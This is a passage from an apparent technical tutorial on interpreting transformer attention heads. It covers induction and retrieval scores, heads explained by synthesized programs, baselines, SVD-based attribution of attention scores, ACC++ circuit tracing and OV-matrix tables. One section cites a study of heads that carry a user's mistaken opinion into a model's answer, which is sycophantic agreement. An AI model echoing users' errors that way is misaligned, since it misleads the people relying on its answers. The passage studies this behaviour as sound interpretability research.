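| 5 | lamp | 2 (seven) | 0.80 | 0.17 |
| 6 | seven | 3 (violet) | 0.60 | 0.14 |
| 7 | violet | 4 (run) | 0.70 | 0.13 |
| Average | | | 0.70 | 0.14 |

The head's score is 0.70, about five times what even attention would give. With a list of 50 tokens, even attention would give only about 0.014, so a score of 0.70 would be about 50 times as high. A head that attends to the previous token would score close to zero, as would one that attends to the earlier occurrence of the current token, which is one position too early.

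In this example, the formula would also give a score of 1 to a head that always attended exactly three positions back without comparing any tokens. Varying the length of the list or running the head on random tokens that do not repeat would expose this.

A high prefix-matching score establishes only the first half of the definition, because an induction head must also copy. Chen, Ying and colleagues (2026) measured both halves in *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models*. They had found ten heads in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that carry a user's mistaken opinion towards the model's answer, and wanted to check whether these were simply induction heads copying the answer the user named. To measure copying, they compared how much each head raised the logit of the correct next token with how much it raised the logits of 512 random tokens. Seven of the model's 1,024 heads were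 in the top 5% on both scores, compared with the two or three expected by chance if the scores were unrelated. None of the ten opinion heads was among the seven.

All ten opinion heads scored near zero on copying, but this does not rule out that they copy the user's answer. The copying score measures only a head's direct effect on the logits, while the opinion heads act through later layers, so they could have copied the answer in a form that only those layers can use. Stronger evidence against copying is that the same heads carried the opinion when the user described the wrong answer without using any of its words.

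Scores from random text can also predict which heads matter on very different inputs. Fedorchenko and Alumäe studied speech recognition systems in which a small trained network converts audio into vectors for an unchanged language model. They blocked attention to the audio in the ten heads with the highest prefix-matching scores on random text. In Llama 3.2-3B, the word error rate rose from about 3.5% to between 7.1% and 8.3%, while blocking it in ten random heads from the same layers made no difference. In Gemma 2-2B, the word error rate rose from about 4% to between 23% and 54%.

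### The retrieval score

Induction heads find a token by matching the one before it. In *Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024) looked for heads that find whatever a question asks about. They hid a sentence, the "needle", in a long unrelated text and asked the model a question that the needle answered. One needle described eating a sandwich in Dolores Park on a sunny day as the best thing to do in San Francisco. They checked that the model could not answer from its training alone, which serves the same purpose as using random tokens in the induction test.

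While the model writes its answer, a head gets credit for a token if two conditions hold: the token is part of the needle, and the head's single highest attention weight falls on that same token inside the needle. If k is the set of tokens in the needle and g is the set of tokens for which the head gets credit, then

retrieval score = |g ∩ k| / |k|

A head that gets credit for nine tokens of a ten-token needle scores 0.9. Wu and colleagues averaged this score over about 600 tests per model, using three needles, 20 text lengths from 1,000 to 50,000 tokens and ten positions for the needle. They called a head a retrieval head if its average was above 0.1. Between 3% and 6% of heads met this threshold, and between 45% and 73% scored zero. Masking the top 50 heads brought every model's score on the needle test below 50, while masking random heads did much less harm.

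An average of 0.5 could come from a head that always copies half the needle or from one that copies all of it half the time. Wu and colleagues therefore also counted how often each head copied at least one token. In a version of Llama 2 7B adapted to long texts, 12 heads did so in every test. The weaker retrieval heads responded only to certain needles or parts of them.

The score is still in use, for example in *From Interpretability to Performance* (2026), but it can miss heads that retrieve information. Because only the highest weight counts, a head that gives 0.45 to an attention sink and 0.40 to the right token gets no credit. The attended token and the generated token must also be identical, so a head that attends to "Paris" and makes the model more likely to write "France" scores zero even though it has retrieved something useful.

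Gema, Alex and Minervini (2026), in *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads*, used questions whose answers depend on the meaning of the needle rather than its wording. Disabling the 50 heads in Qwen3-8B with the highest retrieval scores lowered a measure of answer quality only from 0.401 to 0.292, whereas disabling 50 heads chosen by what they write reduced it to zero. A head that rarely copies literally, and so has a low retrieval score, may still play a part in retrieval.

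### Programs that predict attention

A rule can also replace a head's attention pattern while the model runs. In a comment published with the paper by Olsson and colleagues, Adam Scherlis of Redwood Research described doing this in two-layer models. Redwood replaced an induction head's pattern with a rule that attends to the first token and to exact induction matches. This recovered about 65% of the predictive performance the model lost when they removed the head. Extending the rule to matches of two consecutive tokens recovered another 10%, so about a quarter of the head's effect came from attention the rule did not describe.

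Writing such rules by hand for hundreds of heads would take a long time. Hayes, Li and Andreas (2026), in *Explaining Attention with Program Synthesis*, had language models write them as Python programs for all 1,664 heads in BERT, GPT-2 small, TinyLlama-1.1B and Llama-3B. They recorded each head's attention on passages from TinyStories, a collection of simple stories, then gave a language model a summary of the strongest attention weights and asked for a function that takes a sentence and returns a full attention pattern. The function could use ordinary tools for analysing grammar but not the activations of the model being explained. Producing all the programs cost about $150.

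To score a program, Hayes and colleagues compare its predicted pattern Â with the real pattern A using intersection over union (IoU):

IoU = Σ min(A(i, j), Â(i, j)) / Σ max(A(i, j), Â(i, j))

Suppose a head gives three tokens weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and the program predicts 1, 0 and 0. Taking the smaller value from each pair gives a total of 0.6, and taking the larger gives 1.4. The IoU is therefore 0.6 / 1.4, or about 0.43, even though the program put 60% of the attention in the right place. In general, if a program places a share s of the attention correctly, its IoU is s / (2 − s).

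Hayes and colleagues then refined each program once. They gave the language model the passages on which its program did best and worst, with the real and predicted patterns, and it wrote a new version. They kept whichever version scored higher on held-out passages. Finally, they tried every program in a model's library on every head and recorded the best match.

The best programs had a mean IoU of 69% for GPT-2, 74% for TinyLlama and 79% for Llama-3B. By the formula above, these scores mean placing roughly 82%, 85% and 88% of the attention correctly. The programs scored well above uniform attention, attention to a random token and attention to one random position throughout. However, an appendix comparing the best programs with those written for each head gives lower means of 61% for GPT-2 and 67% for TinyLlama. BERT, whose heads can also attend to later tokens, was much harder to fit.

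That appendix also shows that the best program for a head was usually one written for another head. This was true of 95.8% of heads in GPT-2 and 99.9% in TinyLlama, where the programs written for the heads themselves had a mean IoU of only 0.28. A head's own program was the best for about one of TinyLlama's 704 heads, which is what choosing programs at random would produce. Hayes and colleagues take this to mean that some programs are general enough to describe many heads. That may be right, but the result also means that showing the language model a particular head's attention did little to help it describe that head, and that the good fits came mainly from searching a large library of generic rules.

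A program can also easily reach a high IoU when the head mostly attends to a sink. If a head gives 90% of its attention to the first token, a program that always predicts the first token scores 0.82, which is above the mean for all three models. The program does not account for the other 10%, which may include everything the head does that matters. An induction head could have this attention pattern on a text with little repetition. None of the three baselines always attends to the first token, so comparing against them does not show how much of the fit comes from sinks.

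Hayes and colleagues next put the programs into the models, replacing the attention patterns of the best-fitted heads first and leaving their values and output matrices alone. Replacing 25% of the heads raised perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, by as little as 16% on average across the three models. They compared this with two controls:

- **Wrong category.** Each head received a program from a different functional category. Perplexity rose by more than 1,000% within the first 5–10% of heads. The categories were not cleanly separate, so some of these programs may have resembled the right ones, which would make the control milder than intended.
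- **Zero ablation.** They set each head's output to zero. In GPT-2 and Llama-3B, this did more damage than the programs at every level they tested. In TinyLlama, the two were indistinguishable until about a quarter of the heads were gone.

The zero-ablation control is more informative because a wrong program is easy to outperform: it can make a previously quiet head write irrelevant content at full strength. In TinyLlama, the 25% result is poor evidence that the programs captured what the heads do, because removing those heads worked as well. Hayes and colleagues conclude that the first heads to be replaced were largely attention sinks.

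The same problem affects their results on six question-answering benchmarks. Replacing 30–40% of the models' heads with programs didn't significantly reduce accuracy, but in GPT-2, deleting the heads gave nearly the same results until about half were gone. Programs did better than deletion only beyond that point, when the replacements reached heads that the model needs for the benchmarks.

### Rules that fail on unfamiliar data

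Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, tested whether simplified accounts of a head stay accurate on unfamiliar data. They studied small transformers trained on nested brackets. A head in the second layer found the most recent unclosed bracket. They replaced parts of its computation with simpler versions and checked whether the model still made the same predictions.

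One simplification kept only the main directions along which the head's keys and queries varied over 1,000 training sequences. With four directions, the simplified model almost always agreed with the original on familiar bracket structures. On new structures, the original was still almost perfectly accurate, but the simplified model often disagreed with it. The main directions seemed to capture coarse features, such as whether a bracket's depth was odd or even, but not the finer distinctions needed for new structures.

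Another simplification gave all the attention to the highest-scoring token. This matched the original model well except on brackets nested more deeply than in training, where it did slightly better. An analyst who relied on it would have expected the model to generalize better than it does.

Friedman and colleagues found a similar gap in four-layer models trained to predict the next character of Java code. They simplified one head at a time and compared the simplified model's predictions with the original's on words that had already appeared in the same function. For one head, which appeared to be an induction head, the two models agreed on 75% of these predictions in Java but on as few as 61% in other programming languages. There was no gap for Java code with deeper nesting, so the size of the gap depends on the task and on how the new data differ.

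These models were far smaller than current language models, but the lesson applies to programs too. Hayes and colleagues measured IoU on held-out passages from TinyStories, the same collection they had used to write the programs. In their benchmarks, models with some heads replaced can still answer questions about other subjects, but this does not show that the programs match the heads' attention on those questions.

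A rule can also hold on new data and still mislead about a head's role. In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) trained 270 small models to classify bracket strings. Two rules fitted the training data equally well: counting the brackets and checking that they nest correctly. The researchers looked for heads whose attention distinguished positions where closing brackets had outnumbered opening ones from all other positions. A head passed if it did this on at least 80% of the relevant strings. Heads that passed also did so on unfamiliar strings 77% of the time, and models that had them usually followed the nesting rule. But removing the heads showed that some types had been suppressing the nesting rule rather than carrying it out.

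### Choosing baselines, thresholds and texts

A good baseline is the simplest rule that could produce a similar score. For a head in a text-generating model, that rule is usually to attend evenly to all earlier tokens, to the token a fixed distance back, or to the first token. Clark and colleagues compared BERT's heads with the best fixed distance, which is a stricter baseline than random attention because the analyst chooses the distance to fit the data.

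*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) proposes another baseline, which is to run the same analysis on copies of the model with randomised weights. If b of B randomised models score at least as high as the real one, the p-value is (1 + b) / (B + 1). With 99 randomised models, the lowest possible p-value is 0.01. An analyst who searches 1,000 heads for the highest score should also take the highest score from each randomised model, since the best of 1,000 heads will score well by chance. This test can show that a method is not finding patterns in noise, but not that the analyst has the right rule, because many different rules would score higher on the real model than on randomised ones.

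When a test disables heads, the comparison heads should come from the same layers, as in the speech experiments. The analyst also needs several random sets, because one may happen to include an important head. *HeadMem* (2026), which studies heads that match the words of a question, used ten random sets. In Qwen2.5, disabling the detected heads did more harm than disabling any random set. The same was true in Llama when each set had 64 heads.

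Thresholds are harder to justify. Olsson and colleagues note that heads fall along a continuum, though some score far above chance. Whether a head passes a fixed cutoff such as 0.1 depends on the details of the test. *In-Context Learning in Speech Language Models* (2026) reports that, in one model, mostly the same heads matched prefixes in random text, random speech and a mixture of both, but their scores varied with the input. A percentile cutoff always selects the same number of heads, such as about 51 for the top 5% of 1,024, even if none of them follows the rule. It is better to set the cutoff from the baseline before looking at the results, and to publish the scores of all heads so that others can try other cutoffs.

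The texts used to find a rule can't also test it. If the analyst chooses among several rules or programs, that choice should be made on a second set of texts, and the final score should come from a third. The test texts should differ from the earlier ones in kind as well as in wording, for example by including code or another language. Some should also test whether the pattern disappears when the rule predicts it will. An induction head, for example, should stop showing its characteristic pattern when nothing repeats. The most useful texts are those on which the rule and its closest rival predict attention to different positions. A repeated list of a different length is enough to distinguish an induction head from a head that attends a fixed distance back.

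## Tracing why a head attends to a token

Even when a head passes every test for a rule such as "attend to the token after an earlier match", those tests may not show what in the tokens makes their scores high. The cause must already be in the residual stream when the head reads it. The stream is a sum of earlier components' outputs, so an analyst can split the score into each component's contribution.

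### Splitting an attention score

Singular value decomposition splits the QK matrix into pairs of directions. The k-th pair has a query-side direction u_k, a key-side direction v_k and a singular value σ_k, which measures how strongly the matrix connects them. The attention score is then a sum with one term for each pair:

score(i, j) = Σ_k (x_i · u_k) σ_k (v_k · x_j) / √d_h

A head with 64-dimensional queries and keys has at most 64 terms. A term is large only if the current token's vector lies partly along u_k and the source token's vector lies partly along v_k.

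The current token's vector x_i is also a sum, made up of the output o_c(i) of each earlier component c at that position. Substituting this sum gives one term for each combination of component and direction:

score(i, j) = Σ_c Σ_k (o_c(i) · u_k) σ_k (v_k · x_j) / √d_h

The analyst can split the source's vector in the same way. The split is exact if the analyst holds the layer normalisation factor constant, and it takes only one run of the model. Anthropic's QK attributions split scores similarly, but into features from a trained dictionary.

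For example, a head attending from "she" in "Mary met John at the store, and she" might have two pairs of directions, one that matches people's names and one that matches gender. After division by √d_h, the singular value is 4 for the name pair and 1 for the gender pair. The vector for "she" has a coordinate of 1 along the name direction and 2 along the gender direction. For simplicity, only three source tokens compete for attention.

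| Source | Name term | Gender term | Score | Attention weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mary | 1 × 4 × 1 = 4 | 2 × 1 × 1 = 2 | 6 | 0.95 |
| John | 1 × 4 × 1 = 4 | 2 × 1 × (−0.5) = −1 | 3 | 0.05 |
| store | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.00 |

The name direction supplies four of Mary's six points, but it also gives John four. Removing it from the query therefore lowers Mary's weight only to 0.84. The gender direction supplies just two of her points, but removing it lowers her weight to 0.50, the same as John's. Softmax depends only on the differences between scores, so explaining why a head attended to Mary always means explaining why it attended to her rather than to the other tokens. In many heads, the main alternative is the attention sink.

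### Whether singular vectors match features

Every matrix has singular vectors, so finding them does not show that the model uses them to represent anything. Franco and Crovella (2024), in *Sparse Attention Decomposition Applied to Circuit Tracing*, found that some singular vectors in GPT-2 correlated with properties of words that mattered for the task they studied. Ahmad, Joshi and Modi (2025), in *Beyond Components*, treat each direction in a head as a possible separate subfunction, but they select the relevant directions by optimisation, so their method is not training-free.

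*Singular Vectors of Attention Heads Align with Features* (Franco, Loughridge and Crovella, 2026) uses a toy model with observable features to find out when such matches should occur. A feature here is a direction that stands for some property, and each token is a sum of randomly chosen features. The model has 20 features in a 10-dimensional space. It jointly learns to recover the features from the token and to attend to a token when the query contains one chosen feature and the key contains another.

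After training, the QK matrix had a single large singular value, whose query-side and key-side directions lay along the chosen query and key features, respectively. In a larger version with 100 features in 50 dimensions, the head had to match 20 pairs of features. All 40 features aligned with singular vectors, and the pairs with higher target scores had larger singular values.

The match arises because the head has to give one pair of features a high score and all others a low one. Franco and colleagues prove that, with a single pair, the best QK matrix has just one pair of singular vectors. If the features are spread evenly in all directions, these vectors are exactly the two chosen features. Otherwise, they are the chosen features corrected for overlap with the rest. With several pairs, the match also requires the features to be nearly orthogonal, because singular vectors are always orthogonal.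 In the toy model, the features became orthogonal during training because overlap made them harder to recover. It is less clear that a language model's features can meet this condition for every head, because hundreds of heads share the residual stream.

Real features are also far from evenly spread. Franco and colleagues used directions from a sparse autoencoder (a separately trained network that rewrites activations as a few active features) as a stand-in for GPT-2's features, and measured an unevenness of between 10 and 55, depending on the layer. Their theorem on approximate alignment covers only values below 0.5, so they distorted the toy model's features by amounts similar to those measured in GPT-2 and retrained the head. The mean cosine similarity between features and singular vectors stayed above 0.75. However, they counted only each feature's best match among ten singular vectors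 in a ten-dimensional space, where a random direction's best match would average about 0.6.

Nobody can directly observe the features in a language model, so the researchers tested a consequence of alignment. If a head attends to a token because of a few features, and each feature lies along one singular vector, then a few terms should account for most of the score. To allow for softmax, they split relative attention (a token's score minus the average score of the other tokens). They tested Pythia-160M, a small model with published training checkpoints, using one prompt and 12 heads that earlier work had linked to the task.

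Many directions contributed to relative attention at the start of training, but by the end a few dominated in many heads, though not all. One to four of a head's 64 directions were usually enough to reach the full relative attention. In GPT-2, a small number of directions was also enough for most of the heads tested, over 128 prompts.

To test whether a few very large singular values could produce the concentration on their own, Franco and colleagues randomly rotated the singular vectors and kept the singular values. The concentration disappeared. The largest contributions also often came from directions with some of the smallest singular values, so an analyst who keeps only the top few singular vectors may discard the ones that contribute most.

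The rotated control is good evidence that trained singular vectors are special. The count of one to four directions is less convincing, because contributions can be negative. If three directions contribute 5, 3 and −4, the total is 4. The first direction alone exceeds that, but the others still matter. The test also can't show what a direction represents. Franco and colleagues accept that some singular vectors may follow directions that many features share. When they gave a toy head more feature pairs than it had dimensions, the least important pairs shared the direction with the smallest singular value, which made them impossible to tell apart. A singular vector is a good candidate for a feature, but the analyst still has to check it.

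Singular vectors of the QK matrix have an advantage over directions found among a head's queries or keys. Yao, Li and Liu (2026) explain in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* that one can stretch the queries and shrink the keys to compensate without changing what the model computes. Angles between queries therefore depend on which of these equivalent versions training happened to produce. Such changes don't affect the QK matrix or its singular vectors, which lie in the residual stream.

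### How ACC++ traces one attention weight

*Pinpointing Attention-Causal Communication in Language Models* (Franco and Crovella, 2025) introduced ACC, a method for finding what earlier components wrote into two tokens that made a head connect them. *Why do attention heads attend where they do?* (Franco and Crovella) describes the goal as finding the smallest set of components and the smallest subspace such that the head would not have attended to the token if those components had not written in that subspace. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (Franco, Rohr and colleagues, 2026) refined ACC into ACC++.

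ACC++ starts with one head and one pair of tokens and lists candidate signals, each the output of one earlier component along one singular vector. A head in the tenth layer of GPT-2 small has 118 earlier components: 108 heads, nine feed-forward layers and the token embedding. With 64 singular vectors, this gives 7,552 candidates for the current token. The original ACC chose components and singular vectors separately, so its signals had more dimensions and were harder to interpret.

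The next step ranks the candidates by their effect on the attention weight. An ordinary gradient works badly here because softmax flattens out. When a token already has nearly all the attention, a small change in its score barely changes its weight, so every candidate looks unimportant. Integrated gradients avoids this by starting with all scores at zero, where attention is even, and raising them together to their actual values. It measures the effect of each candidate at every stage and averages the results:

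IG(m) = ∫₀¹ p_s(t) [c_m(s) − Σ_j p_j(t) c_m(j)] dt

Here c_m(j) is what candidate m adds to the score of source token j, s is the token the head attends to, and p_j(t) is the attention weight of token j when all scores are at a fraction t of their final values. The bracket compares what the candidate adds to the attended token's score with its average addition across all tokens, so a candidate that raises every score equally gets zero. ACC++ approximates the integral in 64 steps.

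In the example with Mary and John, suppose an earlier head supplies the whole name coordinate of "she". The token's embedding supplies 1.5 of the gender coordinate, and a feed-forward layer supplies the other 0.5. Integrated gradients assigns 0.33 to the embedding, 0.17 to the earlier head and 0.11 to the feed-forward layer. The unrounded values add up to 0.62, which is the rise in Mary's weight from 0.33 under even attention to 0.95. The original ACC used relative attention instead of softmax, and relative attention would have rated the name and gender directions almost equally, at 2 and 2.5.

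ACC++ then removes the highest-ranked candidate, recomputes the attention, and repeats until the weight falls below a threshold of k/d, where d is the number of tokens the head can attend to and k is between 1.5 and 2.5. With three tokens and k at 2.5, the threshold is 0.83. Removing the embedding's gender contribution lowers Mary's weight to 0.67, so the search stops after one signal. The name direction also helps the head attend to Mary rather than "store", but it does not appear in the result. ACC++ finds enough causes to bring the weight below the threshold, but not necessarily all of them. The greedy search also does not guarantee the smallest such set.

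The method repeats the search on the source token, removing each candidate from all source tokens at once because competing tokens may carry the same signal.

To build a circuit for a whole prompt, ACC++ starts with the components that directly raise the logit of the answer. It traces the attention of the heads among them, then that of the earlier heads that wrote the signals, and continues until no attention is left to trace. When a feed-forward layer wrote a signal, the trace ends there and doesn't show what caused that layer's output.

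Rotary position encoding, and the constant biases that some models add to queries and keys, prevent a single QK matrix from giving the right scores. ACC++ moves both into the token vectors. For rotary encoding without biases, the new vector for the current token is

x̃_i = x_i W_Q R_i W_Q⁺

where R_i is the rotation for position i and W_Q⁺ is the pseudoinverse of W_Q, which satisfies W_Q⁺ W_Q = I. Multiplying x̃_i by W_Q gives the rotated query x_i W_Q R_i, as required. The same step works for keys, so each head needs only one decomposition. The drawback is that a singular vector no longer corresponds to one fixed direction in the residual stream, because the direction a component has to write along changes with position.

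### Smaller circuits

Franco and colleagues mainly tested ACC++ on indirect object identification, in which a model must complete a sentence such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave the bottle to" with "Mary". Other researchers had already mapped a circuit for this task in GPT-2 small by intervening on its heads. The table gives the average size of the circuits from both methods. A node is a component at a token position, and an edge is a signal between two nodes.

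| Model | Nodes, ACC | Nodes, ACC++ | Edges, ACC | Edges, ACC++ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 205 | 85 | 639 | 154 |
| Pythia-160M | 123 | 76 | 354 | 147 |
| Gemma-2 2B | 688 | 87 | 7,086 | 215 |

In GPT-2, the number of edges also fell from 594 to 81 on a task about comparing years and from 263 to 28 on one about choosing pronouns. The smaller circuits matched reference circuits about as well as the larger ones did. Most signals used a single singular vector.

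A higher threshold k gives a smaller circuit. Franco and colleagues chose k from the point where the distribution of attention weights bends, which they acknowledge is a rule of thumb. Tracing takes 5 to 10 seconds per prompt on ordinary processors for the smaller models, and about a minute on a GPU for Gemma.

### Putting signals into words

A traced signal is a vector, so the next step is to find what it represents. Franco and colleagues automated this for about 51,000 signals from 100 prompts. For each signal, they searched a large text collection for the pairs of tokens that matched it most strongly. One language model read the top 40 examples and wrote a short description. Another then judged whether the description fitted each of 40 examples, 20 from the top of the list and 20 chosen at random.

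| | Sparse autoencoder features | GPT-2 small | Pythia-160M | Gemma-2 2B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median accuracy | 0.76 | 0.70 | 0.65 | 0.60 |
| Median precision | – | 0.68 | 0.62 | 0.58 |
| Median recall | – | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.80 |
| Interpretable signals | – | 63% | 50% | 31% |

Guessing would give an accuracy of 0.50. The figure for sparse autoencoders comes from an earlier study, so the comparison is rough. Franco and colleagues note that sparse autoencoders have an advantage because they are trained to separate features. Recall is high and precision low because many descriptions are vague. The medians for Gemma imply that the judge accepted roughly 60% of the random examples as well as 80% of the top ones.

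A signal counted as interpretable if the judge accepted significantly more top examples than random ones, after a correction for the number of signals tested. This criterion is lenient, and the test also has two weaknesses. First, the 20 top examples were among the 40 that the first model had used to write the description, so they did not test it on new text. Second, the controls were random passages rather than the top examples for a random direction. Bolukbasi and colleagues found that such examples can look just as meaningful in BERT. The true shares of meaningful signals may therefore be lower than 63%, 50% and 31%. Even if these figures are accurate, more than two thirds of Gemma's signals have no usable description.

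One signal that matters in GPT-2 is labeled "the second element in a parallel pair or sequence". Most of the examples shown for it come from code and mathematics, such as a 2 after a 1 or "ballY" after "ballX". In the traced prompt, the signal helps a head attend to "Kelly" in "Jack and Kelly". The label fits both uses, but most of the evidence for it comes from text unlike the prompt.

### How wording and language change the circuit

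Because ACC++ traces each prompt separately, it can show whether a model solves the same task in different ways. Franco and colleagues wrote 3,000 prompts that combined 15 wordings with both orders of the two names. They measured how much the circuits for each pair of prompts overlapped, counting an edge as shared only if it used the same singular vector, and then grouped similar circuits.

GPT-2's circuits split cleanly into two groups by the order of the names. Pythia's circuits grouped by wording instead, and Gemma's did not closely follow either. The groups were less distinct when the researchers compared only which heads and feed-forward layers took part. Much of the difference between groups therefore lies in the signals that components exchange, which a list of important heads would not show.

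They then compared one typical GPT-2 circuit from each group. In both, head 9 in layer 9 (counting from zero) copies the right name to the end of the sentence. When that name comes second, as in "Jack and Kelly", four earlier heads mark "Kelly" as the second item in a pair, and the copying head uses this mark to find the name. When the right name comes first, the copying head can't use that signal and relies on more general cues about sentence structure. The incoming signals on the query side had a negative cosine similarity. This account of why the circuits differ is plausible, but it rests on two prompts and on labels written by a language model.

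To compare circuits across languages, Franco and colleagues ran mGPT, a multilingual model, on 800 prompts in English, Spanish, French and Portuguese. The circuits for all four languages shared most of their components. They grouped first by the order of the names and then by language, with Spanish and Portuguese mixing more than the others. The average distance between two languages' circuits correlated with their difference in syntax (0.83) and their distance in the language family tree (0.88). In Gemma, the correlations were 0.80 and 0.84, respectively.

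These correlations come from the six pairs formed by only four languages, and Franco and colleagues call them suggestive. Related languages also have many similar words, which could make their circuits look alike even if the model represents nothing about grammar or ancestry.

### Starting from a known feature

An analyst who already has a feature in mind can search for it directly. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (Lee, Belinkov and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to do this without training. The method averages the products of a head's query and key vectors over tokens that match on the feature, does the same for tokens that don't match, and subtracts one average from the other. The singular vectors of the difference show where the feature lies in the head's queries and keys.

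In Llama 3.1-8B, some heads pick out the items in a list that belong to a requested category. Five categories, including fruits, animals and vehicles, each took up a single direction. Swapping two items' coordinates along these directions moved much of the attention from one item to the other, far more than swapping along random directions did. Some attention stayed where it was, so these heads also use information outside these five directions.

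In another test, the model had to recall which box held an object, such as the jam. Some heads found the box partly by its place in the list and partly by the object's identity. Lee and colleagues divided each attention score into a part due to order, a part due to identity and a remainder that is still unexplained. However, they divided the scores using the head's queries, so the argument of Yao and colleagues applies. Rescaling the queries and keys against each other could change the size of each part without changing the model.

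### From attention to the answer

ACC++ counts a signal as a cause if removing it would lower an attention weight enough. This does not show that the attention matters for the model's answer. The head might move nothing useful from the token, or a later component might compensate if the attention were removed. Starting the trace from components that raise the answer's logit helps, but each step back guarantees only an effect on attention.

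Franco and colleagues checked this on indirect object identification by removing some of the signals during a run. This changed the model's performance more than removing random signals did, even though the residual stream vectors barely changed (cosine similarity close to 0.99). The signals therefore often affect the answer, but the result does not validate every edge in a circuit.

A trace can leave out part of how a model reaches a prediction. In one translation prompt that Franco and colleagues traced, an English sentence says that Mary gave the speaker a book and a card, and its French translation stops at "une", just before the word for "card". Gemma assigns "carte" a probability of 0.99, compared with about 0.08 without the English sentence. Two heads in the trace attend from "une" to "card", but together they supply less than a fifth of the direct contribution to the logit for "carte".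 Four later feed-forward layers supply about two thirds. These layers may well depend on information the two heads moved from the English sentence, but we can't confirm this from the trace because it stops at feed-forward layers.

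## Reading what a head can write from its weights

Tracing an attention score explains why a head reads from a token, but not what it then writes. An analyst can use the head's OV matrix to work out what it would write for each token in the vocabulary, without running the model on any text.

### A table of input and output tokens

The analyst multiplies the OV matrix by the embedding matrix on one side and the unembedding on the other:

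M = E W_V W_O U

Here E has one row per vocabulary token, and the unembedding U has one column per token. Row s of M lists how much the head would add to every token's logit if it gave all its attention to token s. Column t lists how much each source token would raise or lower the logit of t. If the head gives s only 30% of its attention, it adds 30% of the row.

In a model with a vocabulary of four tokens, a head might have this table (the values are invented):

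| Attended token | France | Paris | Egypt | Cairo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| France | 0.5 | 3.0 | −0.2 | 1.1 |
| Paris | 1.4 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Egypt | −0.1 | 2.2 | 0.4 | 1.8 |
| Cairo | 0.2 | 0.9 | 1.3 | 0.7 |

When the head attends to "France", it mostly promotes "Paris". When it attends to "Egypt", it also promotes "Paris" most, with "Cairo" close behind.

Elhage and colleagues read tables like this for one-layer models without feed-forward layers. In these models, the table gives a head's effect on the logits exactly, apart from the scaling by layer normalisation. In one of their examples, attending to "Israel" raises the logit of "nes". This makes sense only because the head attends from the token "K", so "nes" continues the word "Knesset", the name of Israel's parliament.

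A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens gives each head a table of 2.5 billion entries. Nobody can read all of it, so the analyst has to summarise the table or choose which rows to look at.

### The eigenvalue test for copying

Copying is the easiest behaviour to summarise, because a copying head maps each token to itself. Elhage and colleagues test for it using the eigenvalues of M. An eigenvector is a weighted combination of tokens that the head maps to a multiple of the same combination of logits, and the eigenvalue is that multiple. If the eigenvalue is positive, the tokens in the combination broadly promote one another. One such combination might give plural words positive weights and singular words negative ones, so that attending to a plural word makes other plural words more likely.

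A random matrix has about as many positive eigenvalues as negative ones, and many complex ones. In the one-layer model that Elhage and colleagues examined, 10 of the 12 heads had mostly positive eigenvalues, and the largest entries in those heads' tables also looked like copying. In a two-layer model, the induction heads were among the heads with the most positive eigenvalues.

The eigenvalues of M take little compute to find. M is the product of a tall matrix, E W_V, and a wide one, W_O U. Multiplying them in the opposite order gives a matrix with the same non-zero eigenvalues that is only as wide as the head's value vectors, often 64 by 64.

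Elhage and colleagues call positive eigenvalues strong evidence of copying rather than proof. A two-token table shows why:

| Attended token | First | Second |
|---|---|---|
| First | −1 | 3 |
| Second | −2 | 4 |

The eigenvalues are 1 and 2, both positive, but attending to the first token lowers that token's own logit. The eigenvalues of any table add up to the sum of its diagonal, so positive eigenvalues guarantee only that tokens promote themselves on average. Positive diagonal entries can mislead too. Every diagonal entry in the table of countries and capitals is positive, but none of the four tokens promotes itself more than it promotes the others. A stricter test counts how often attending to a token raises its own logit more than any other.

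The eigenvalue test can also detect copying that the stricter count would miss. In slightly larger models, Elhage and colleagues often saw heads that copied a mixture of gender, number and tense from nearby words, which helps the model choose the right pronoun or verb form.

Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025) explains why the test works. In a small model, a token's embedding is close to what an early layer uses to represent "this token is X", and its unembedding direction is close to what a late layer uses for "say X next". A copying head converts the first into the second, so its table has large values along the diagonal. The same account explains why the table misses some heads. A previous-token head converts "this token is X" into "the previous token was X". Later heads use this information, but it promotes no particular output, so the head's table may look like noise even though the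 head does something simple.

### Successor heads and the first feed-forward layer

Dar, Geva and colleagues (2022), in *Analyzing Transformers in Embedding Space*, extended these tables to a full language model, GPT-2 medium, covering both its attention and feed-forward weights. GPT-2 uses the same matrix for embedding and unembedding, so the table for a head becomes E W_V W_O Eᵀ. As a check, they fine-tuned the model on film reviews and projected the changes in its weights onto the vocabulary. The top tokens were words used to praise or criticise films.

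A head in the middle of a model does not read raw embeddings, however, because earlier layers have added their output to them. An analyst who wants to avoid running text can still include one of those layers, the first feed-forward network, because it processes each token separately. The table then becomes

M = F(E) W_V W_O U

where F is the first feed-forward network, applied to each row of E.

Gould, Ong and colleagues (2023), in *Successor Heads*, used this version to look for heads that map a token to the next one in a sequence, such as "Monday" to "Tuesday" or "first" to "second". Their test set covered eight kinds of sequence, including numbers up to 200, months and letters of the alphabet. A head passes on a token if it gives the successor a higher logit than any other token of the same kind. Its successor score is the share of tokens on which it passes, and a head that scores above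 one half counts as a successor head.

Gould and colleagues found successor heads in GPT-2, Pythia and Llama 2 models with 31 million to 12 billion parameters, though some models, such as GPT-2 Large, had none. In Pythia-1.4B, the best head scored eight times as high as the runner-up. They also tried Roman numerals, which they had left out of the original test. Many successor heads, including all those in the Pythia models they tested, handled these well too, but the one in the original Llama-7B did not.

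The table now includes a feed-forward network, but the attention head still does the incrementing. Gould and colleagues checked this with the tuned lens, a trained tool that estimates what a model would predict from an intermediate layer. After the first feed-forward network, the lens gave the right successor less than 1% of the time. It predicted common continuations instead, such as "time" after "first" and "morning" after "Sunday". In their explanation, the first feed-forward network puts tokens into the form that the head reads, and the head's output is in the form that the unembedding reads.

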